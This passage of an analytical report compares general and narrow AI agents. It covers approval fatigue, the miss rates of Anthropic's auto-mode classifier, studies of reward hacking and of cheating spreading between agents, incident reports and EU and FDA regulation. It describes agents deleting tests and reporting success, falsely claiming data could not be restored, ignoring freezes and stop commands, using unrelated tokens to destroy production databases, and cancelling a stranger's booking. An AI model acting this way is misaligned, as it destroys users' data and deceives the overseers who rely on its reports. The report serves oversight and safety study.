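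A high approval rate can be appropriate because most requests are harmless, but users learn to expect harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a programmer sees 100 a day, a dangerous request will arrive about once every ten days. Approving any of the other requests without reading it will save time and cause no harm.

Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, and refusals were rarer later in a session. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early on, but about 5% after they had already handled 50 or more requests. The testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline.

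Many users also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. An inventory that lists a product as having approval gates can therefore overstate how often users approve its actions.

### How auto mode reviews actions

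Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a middle path between approving everything and skipping permission checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it works as follows:

1. The agent can read files and edit those inside its project without any review.
2. A separate check scans web pages, files and other material the agent reads, and adds a warning if it finds what looks like a prompt injection.
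3. Before any other action, a classifier decides whether the user authorised it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something harmful.
4. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check then reasons about the flagged actions.
5. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

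Besides the comparison with paid testers and the prompt-injection trials, Anthropic has published these results:

| What Anthropic examined | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions | The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | It missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | It missed 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | It missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements |
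| Real sessions already flagged for a safety review | 2.4% with auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 6.3% with manual approval |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for everyday work, but it represents only nine missed actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In the comparison of flagged sessions, people chose which mode to use and may have chosen differently for risky work, so it was not a controlled experiment.

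The system is practical because it rarely blocks harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. At the rates for real actions, the classifier would block 83 of the dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Most blocks would be false alarms, which would annoy a person who had to deal with each one, but an agent can usually try another approach.

In most of the misses Anthropic studied, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "clean up" as permission to delete something the user wanted to keep. Vague requests are a particular problem for general agents because their users rarely list everything the agent may do. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous cases in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions.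 Authorisation is easier to judge in a narrow job because the designer can decide in advance which actions it includes.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly. But he objects that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the comparison with paid testers, and that the evidence comes from Anthropic and a company it hired. He also doubts that any classifier can recognise a harmful step that looks like a routine part of the work. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm if an attack succeeded.

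Companies can combine the two approaches. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes how Gusto, a payroll software company, restricts an agent's permissions before auto mode reviews its actions. A Gusto engineer still checks every action himself when an agent works on live systems. OpenAI has also moved away from relying on the user alone. Its Codex agent can pass approval decisions to a separate reviewer agent, as Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

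Work that passes between agents needs extra checks. When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so even an unauthorised task looks legitimate. Auto mode reviews the task when the first agent delegates it, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back. A company that connects narrow assistants from several suppliers would have to set up similar checks itself, since no single supplier sees both the original request and everything that followed.

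### How personal agents ask for consent

Personal agents need users' consent for actions ranging from reading one message to spending money. Users usually grant access to accounts and files first. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) that Cowork users choose a folder, where the agent then reads, edits and creates files without step-by-step prompts. Choosing one folder clearly limits the agent's access, but connecting an email account is a bigger decision because it can expose years of old messages and all future ones.

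For email and calendars, the important difference is between reading and sending, and Claude's apps let users set permissions for each separately. Agents usually ask for approval before completing a purchase, as ChatGPT Agent does, and OpenAI's dots need approval even to request a refund. But Perplexity's Comet treats the user's original request as enough approval to make a purchase.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A classifier would therefore replace many requests for the user's approval, even for people who had never used a programming agent. Anthropic says its published test data is specific to Claude Code. The results may not apply as well to personal tasks, because a mistaken email or payment is harder to undo than a change to a program.

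The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that personal agents should ask fewer and more informative questions. An owner can judge a request like "Buy this television from this shop for $480?" but not one like "Allow the agent to click?" Fixed limits would help when the owner isn't paying attention. A spending cap of $100 a week, for instance, would hold even if the owner carelessly approved a series of purchases. The developer of a narrow shopping assistant can build in such limits, while the owner of a general agent may have to set different ones for shopping, email and files.

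### How often agents cheat when working alone

People who stop approving each step rely more on the finished work and on the agent's account of it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% and severe attempts to evade monitoring in about another 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it couldn't convert but reported that it had converted the set. A user who read only the summary would have thought the job was complete.

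Supervisors may not find out that an agent cheated by asking it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Most would not admit it when asked.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often different models cheat on ordinary tasks. In reward hacking, as this cheating is known, a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

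| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

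The scenarios presumably offer a tempting shortcut, so the cheating rates don't predict how often a model will cheat in daily use. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that such cheating is a warning about more serious settings. That is plausible, but Gray Swan's scores are for ordinary tasks, so they don't test it directly.

The choice of model matters for both general and narrow agents. If a job has ten independent stages, each with the same opportunity to cheat as one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the chance of at least one cheat is about 8% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 34% with Claude Opus 5.5. The result is the same whether one general agent completes all ten stages or ten narrow agents using the same model complete one each.

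Narrow permissions can still prevent some forms of cheating. A storage assistant with permission to delete only its own team's files could not have deleted the other team's. The supervisor of a general agent with wider access would have to rely more on the model's behaviour or on a check before each deletion.

No model was best on every risk. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting prompt injection, despite their higher cheating rates. A company could choose a different model for each narrow assistant, depending on whether the assistant reads messages from strangers or mostly does work whose results are hard to check. A general agent that runs on one model needs that model to be good at resisting prompt injection and at avoiding cheating.

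### How cheating spreads between agents

Tests of single agents can miss problems that appear only when agents work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to stop and report a task they could not complete. An agent that passed the faulty test by writing code just to satisfy it had therefore cheated.

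Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who worked without it. A small change to a scaffold can therefore make an agent much less reliable, even if the model and the formal rules stay the same.

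The effect also depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86%. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the increase was smaller, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Rejecting cheats did not stop cheating from spreading among the agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record where other agents could read them, and 59 of the agents that saw the cheat there still cheated. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

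Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, but 82% cheated if the record showed that it had. So if a supervisor is slow to correct one agent's mistake, the other agents can become harder to correct.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

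Even without teammates to copy, a general agent can carry a habit from one task to the next. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session for each task may therefore make a general agent safer, but the agent would lose some of the shared context that makes it useful.

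Narrow agents that never see each other's work can't copy cheats from it, but they could if a company connected them through a shared record. Vaid's agents all worked on programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread among specialists with different jobs. A billing agent may have little use for a shortcut that a scheduling agent found. But if both can read a record showing that the system accepts false reports of completed work, either could start filing false reports.

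## What incident reports show

Tests like Vaid's show how agents fail under conditions a researcher set up. Incident reports describe what went wrong for real users, what they lost and whether they got it back. Many of the best-documented cases involve agents with broad permissions. Some were programming agents, which serve one profession but in these cases had access to much more than their task required.

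### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a programming agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent several days building an application with it. The agent could change the live database as well as the code. Lemkin declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

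Lemkin noticed the loss himself. The agent then told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data. He tried it and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could recover.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), a report by The Register copied in the AI Incident Database, describes a second attempt at a freeze on 20 July, which the agent broke within seconds. Lemkin concluded that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

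Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most useful, because an agent that can reach only the development database can't delete live records, even if it ignores every instruction.

### An OpenClaw agent in a full inbox

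OpenClaw is an open-source general agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked it to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she agreed.

Yue had reason to trust the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's working memory. The software compressed the conversation to make room and lost Yue's instruction to wait, which was the safeguard. Liu had warned of a different problem with this kind of compression, that it can leave auditors without a usable record.

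The agent began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot reproduced in Willison (2026) shows Yue sending four messages in about three minutes, including "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept working. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. By then it had removed hundreds of emails. The commands in the screenshot move messages to the trash, so she could probably have recovered many of them.

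The agent's task was to make suggestions, which it could have done with read-only access to the inbox and no permission to delete anything. The weeks of testing missed the fault because the test inbox was too small to trigger it.

Within days, OpenClaw's developers added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't mention Yue, but these phrases match two of her messages. The agent apologised and saved a rule to its memory that it must show a plan and get approval first. Like the rule it had lost, this one is only text for the model to follow.

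### PocketOS and a key to the whole account

The PocketOS case in April 2026 did more harm because other businesses depended on the data. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company's programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing.

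The agent ran into a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for the whole account at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

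Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware later reported that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Crane had published his account before then, so anyone who read only that would think PocketOS had permanently lost three months of data.

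*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the customer could change their mind. Deletion requests from other software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request, and to the backups.

Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the setup process hadn't made the right choice obvious. On either account, an agent with a small job in a test environment could use a token that gave access to everything the company had.

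PocketOS had also given the agent written rules against destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and news coverage emphasized this "confession". Replit's agent had similarly described itself as panicking. These statements are weak evidence of what caused either failure, because a model writes them afterwards in response to an accusing question. The record of the commands each agent ran is more reliable.

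### Harm to people who never used the agent

An agent can also harm people who have no say in how it works. In August 2026, an OpenClaw agent was working for someone who was fourth on the waiting list at an Australian gym. It discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. According to the message Willison quotes, the agent tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, then told its user that they had moved up to third. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) presents the incident as the latest of several stories about agents going rogue.

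The gym could easily restore a place on a waiting list if someone told it what had happened. The agent's user could read about the cancellation in the chat, but the person who lost the place had no such record and might have assumed the gym had made a mistake.

It can also be hard to tell how much the agent decided for itself. In February 2026 an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used charting library, after he rejected its code. Willison thought an agent could have done this alone, but noted that a person could just as easily have told it to.

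A dispute over a Swedish television programme raises the same difficulty. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a newspaper's report from October 2026 that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*. The backup system had also failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both explanations may be right, since a person presumably gave the agent access to the server, but a database that records one cause per incident could list only one of them.

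### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known failure of a narrow assistant dates from November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the discount, but the airline refused.

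The chatbot answered questions and had no part in deciding refunds. Nobody at Air Canada caught its error before Moffatt complained, and he had a screenshot as proof. An employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline would update it, but the airline still wouldn't pay. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. Ars Technica reported that week that the chatbot seemed to be gone from the airline's website.

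Moffatt got his money back, but it took more than a year. His conversation with the chatbot predates ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot probably didn't use a modern language model. That makes the case poor evidence of how often today's assistants make such mistakes, but it is still a good example of how a wrong answer causes harm when a customer believes it and spends money.

### Klarna's return to human staff

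In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer-service conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's total. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant for much of the work.

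There was no single accident to report. Siemiatkowski's comments suggest that some customers needed a person and didn't get one soon enough, but the comments don't show how many. If only 1% of that first month's conversations had gone badly, that would have been 23,000 conversations. In each, the customer might have lost half an hour or had to pay a late fee, and very few would have led to a news story.

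Klarna could reverse its staffing policy, although hiring and training people takes time. It couldn't do much for customers who had already given up.

### Binance's internal AI tool

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. They used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to the company's findings as summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

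Reports of the Binance theft differ on what AI contributed. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) describes attackers who controlled engineers' computers for months and used an AI tool to reach the systems that manage the exchange's wallets. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) describes several AI tools that helped the attackers reach the wallet engineers' devices. In both accounts, AI helped the attackers move from one part of the company to another, which is different from choosing to steal or sending the money.

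The internal tool in the Binance theft was probably not a narrow assistant. "Internal" describes who used it, not how many jobs it could do. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) links the theft to programming with AI, and programming agents often have wide access. The case is better evidence about access inside a company than about narrow products.

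A security expert quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* saw the theft as a sign of both failures in workplace AI security and the risk from fake interviews. Fake interviews and tampered software are old methods, so the theft might have happened without the AI tool, though perhaps more slowly or with more risk of being discovered.

Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours. Radar Digital reports that $2.85 billion was blocked. If all of that was part of the stolen total, about $3.5 billion was not blocked. Binance also said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, which protects customers but does not mean the stolen assets were recovered. The company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI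 tool used in $6.3bn heist*.

### Causes, reach and reversibility

| Case | Main cause | Who was affected | What could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Excess permission | One company | The deletion, through a rollback |
| OpenClaw inbox | Excess permission and a stop command that didn't work | One user | Probably many of the deletions |
| PocketOS | Excess permission | One company and the rental businesses it served | The data loss, but not the disruption |
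| Gym booking | A booking system that let the agent cancel a stranger's place | Someone on the waiting list | The cancellation, if the gym found out |
| Swedish television | Disputed; access to the server and a failed backup | A production company and a broadcaster | Nothing directly; editors had to repeat the work |
| Air Canada | Wrong answer | One known customer | The financial loss, after a tribunal case |
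| Klarna | Too little access to human staff, by the company's account | An unknown number of customers | The staffing policy |
| Binance | Attackers misused an internal tool | The exchange and its customers | Part of the loss |

Lemkin, Yue and PocketOS had each told their agents not to do what the agents then did, but these instructions did not limit what the agents were technically able to do. The most useful changes afterwards were outside the model: separate databases, a 48-hour delay and a stop command that recognises more phrases. Most builders in Lyu and colleagues' survey also favoured limits of this kind.

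None of the eight cases has been traced to prompt injection, although it is central to the security argument about combined permissions. Attackers used the AI tool in the Binance case, but the reports don't attribute this to hidden instructions in something the tool read. Researchers, rather than victims, revealed the weakness in Perplexity's Comet. Successful attacks may be rare, or victims may not know that an agent was involved. An owner would soon notice a deleted database but might never find out that an agent had sent a copy of a private email to a stranger.

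### Did a narrow job limit the damage?

If each agent had been able to do only what its task required, it could still have done its job, but none of the three deletions could have happened. Replit's agent would have had a test copy of the database, and Yue's would have had read-only access to her inbox. The token that PocketOS created for web addresses would have worked only for web addresses.

The tasks in these cases were narrow. Yue wanted a list of suggestions, and PocketOS wanted routine work in a test environment. The narrow tasks gave no protection because the agents were able to do much more than the tasks required. So a company that buys a product for a single job but connects it with an administrator's password could have a similar accident.

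Air Canada's chatbot already had close to the minimum permissions, and tighter ones would not have helped. It couldn't pay out money or cancel a flight, but it could still give a wrong answer, and a customer acted on one. To prevent that, the airline would have had to check the chatbot's answers against its policy or pass refund questions to a person.

A narrow assistant can also repeat one mistake many times. If 1,000 travellers had received the same answer as Moffatt and each had lost C$650, the total would have been C$650,000. Most might not have had a screenshot or thought the sum worth a legal dispute. By contrast, an agent that deletes a company's database usually does it once, and its owner finds out quickly.

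Narrow scope limited the damage in Air Canada's case and changed the kind of damage. Wrong answers and poor service are less dramatic than deletions, but they may take longer to notice and affect more people. A general agent can also give wrong answers, so its broad permissions add the risk of deletions to that existing risk.

Whether a loss could be reversed depended less on the agent than on the systems around it. Lemkin recovered his data because Replit had a rollback, and Crane recovered his because Railway could still retrieve deleted files. The Swedish producers had no working backup. Without Replit's rollback, the same agent behaviour would have caused a permanent loss.

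### Why incident counts are not failure rates

These cases establish that certain failures happen. They can't show how often, or whether general agents fail more than narrow assistants.

One reason is that publicity is selective. Yue's post had almost 10 million views by early March, and speakers discussed it on the main stage of a technology conference in Barcelona (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). An AI safety specialist losing control of an AI agent makes a good story, but few people would have heard about it if an accountant had lost the same emails.

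Incident databases share this bias because they rely heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) covers Yue's case using one article, and an editor created the entry almost four months after the event. The database also groups later cases with the same cause, harm and AI system under the first report. If ten more people lost emails in the same way, it might still list only one incident.

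Databases can differ on what happened in the same incident. Incident 1542 describes an agent that "attempted to delete" emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds. An AI system wrote the OECD's summary. A researcher counting only completed deletions would include the case based on the OECD's entry but not based on Incident 1542.

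Larger collections have the same limits. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, gathers 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, so it benefits when companies worry about them. Even if all 188 cases are accurate, the failure rate depends on how many tasks agents performed. It would be about one in 5,300 if they performed a million tasks and about one in 5.3 million if they performed a billion.

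The share of failures that anyone reports is also unknown, and it probably differs between the two kinds of product. Suppose a database lists 100 failures of general agents and 20 of narrow assistants:

| | General agents | Narrow assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 100 | 20 |
| Share of failures that people report | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Actual failures | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Tasks performed | 10 million | 100 million |
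| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

In this invented example, general agents account for five times as many reports as narrow assistants but fail half as often. Different assumptions would reverse the result, and we cannot tell from incident reports which assumptions are right.

A developer could get better evidence from its own records. It knows how many tasks its agents performed, and it could have people check a random sample of them, including tasks that nobody complained about. It would also need to sort the failures by severity, because a late reply to a customer and a deleted database shouldn't count the same. For narrow assistants, the reviewers would need to follow some customers for weeks, since Moffatt didn't learn that the answer he received was wrong until the airline rejected his claim.

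## How law and outside review treat each kind

Developers hold the records that would show how often their agents fail, and few will publish them unless a law, a contract or an outside reviewer requires it. Lawmakers can attach such duties to a product's intended purpose, the use its maker declares, so that every product sold for screening job applicants, for example, has to meet the same standards. They can also attach duties to a model's general capability, which would require the developer of any sufficiently powerful model to test it, whatever other companies build with it.

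Rules based on a product's stated purpose suit narrow assistants, because a maker has to say what its product does to sell it. A company that advertises an agent for almost any computer task hasn't stated a particular purpose, even though those tasks include hiring and medicine.

### The EU's two sets of duties

The European Union's AI Act uses both approaches. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the maker intends it for a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment or education, or as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts. Regulators identify the intended purpose from the maker's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which this report calls foundation models.

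| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The system's intended purpose | The model's generality, with stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk" |
| Who has most of the duties | The provider, which sells the finished system under its own name | The developer of the model |
| Main duties | Manage risks, check training data, keep technical documents and logs, test accuracy and security, and make human oversight possible | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and summarise the training data |
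| Extra duties | The deployer, which uses the system in its work, must supervise it | For systemic risk: test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| Starting date | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2025 for new models |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate models for other reasons.

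The EU has delayed its high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026 but now start in December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. The maker of a hiring assistant therefore has until then to meet them, while a developer of a new foundation model has had duties since 2025. Laws on discrimination and data protection already apply to employers that use either kind of product. The amendment also gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

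The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The summary *AI Agents Fall Under Existing AI System and GPAI Rules* explains that agents count as AI systems, and that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help qualify it as a systemic risk. So the actions an agent can take can affect the duties of the company that trained its model. Whether the agent itself is high-risk still depends on its purpose.

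### Screening 200 job applicants

Suppose a specialist company builds a hiring assistant on an OpenAI model, and an employer uses it to rank applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the specialist is the provider of a high-risk system and must test and document it for that use. The employer, as the deployer, must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. OpenAI has duties for the model but isn't responsible under these rules for how the assistant ranks people.

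The employer can't avoid the rules by having a recruiter make the final choice. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. A hiring assistant at L2 would be in the same class as one at L5. The Act exempts some minor tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people, and ranking applicants usually involves profiling.

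Now suppose the employer has no hiring assistant, and a recruiter instead connects a general agent to the company's email and asks it to rank the same 200 people. The work is identical, but responsibility depends on what the agent's maker has told its customers.

| What the maker tells customers | Likely provider of the high-risk system | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can screen job applicants | The agent's maker | The maker must test and document the agent for hiring |
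| Customers must not use the agent for hiring | The employer, if it uses the agent for hiring anyway | The employer takes on duties written for software companies |
| The agent can do almost any office work | Open to dispute | Neither company may have prepared for the duties |

The employer becomes responsible in the second case because the Act treats anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one as its new provider. The original maker must then share the technical information the new provider needs, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. One sentence in the terms of service could therefore make the employer responsible for the agent and let the maker withhold the documents the employer needs to meet that responsibility. A company with 30 staff couldn't realistically test a general agent to the required standard, so its only sensible choice would be not to use the agent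 for job applications.

The third case is the most difficult because it best describes how companies sell general agents. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. Under the draft, regulators would interpret intended purpose strictly and consider all of a maker's materials together. Terms of service that ban using the agent for hiring may not help much if the maker's advertisements show it sorting CVs. A company also couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by giving each step to a different agent, because regulators would assess the whole chain as one system.

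DLA Piper (2026) answers four questions for companies about the draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act, starting with one about multi-purpose systems. These answers aren't final because, as the firm points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. In *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) still expect the guidelines to influence how regulators classify systems.

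The legal tests also assume that the employer decided to use AI for hiring, but a recruiter with a general agent might use it for that without telling anyone. The employer can reduce this risk by denying the agent access to its recruitment records, which doesn't require settling who the provider is.

### Medical software and intended use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates medical devices according to their intended use. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions, as long as the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency still judges a product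 by its intended use, including how its labels and marketing describe it, and not by its underlying technology.

The revision gave makers of clinical tools more freedom. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician. The FDA's commissioner at the time presented the change as a way to promote AI innovation, but *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

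A general chatbot can answer many of the same questions as a regulated product. For example, a patient might enter a week of high blood-pressure readings and ask whether to double a dose of lisinopril. If the patient asks an app sold for adjusting blood-pressure medicine, the answer is part of the app's intended use, and the FDA can ask for evidence that it is safe. A chatbot sold for general use might give the same answer word for word, but its maker never declared that it was for adjusting medicine.

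OpenAI came closer to the boundary in January 2026 with ChatGPT Health, which uses uploaded health records to explain test results and help people prepare for appointments. OpenAI says in its marketing that the product isn't for diagnosis or for screening symptoms. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's centre for health law, suggests that OpenAI was plausibly trying to avoid the definition of a medical device, and argues that a maker's own claims about intended use aren't enough to do so. That argument is stronger for a product with "health" in its name than for an ordinary chatbot. The regulatory difference between specialised and general systems doesn't match any settled difference in quality, since the two medical comparisons described earlier disagreed about which gave better answers.

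### What the FDA proposed in 2026

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and changes no policy, according to the paper's web page. The comment period closed on 19 October.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes grading risk on two scales. The first measures how independently the software acts, from only informing, to directing a clinician towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. An autonomous system that reorders skin cream might therefore be rated less risky than a supervised one that adjusts a heart drug.

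Under the FDA's scheme, a maker that removed a step requiring a person's approval would move its product into a higher risk category, even if the product's purpose stayed the same. The EU's classification, by contrast, doesn't depend on a person's involvement.

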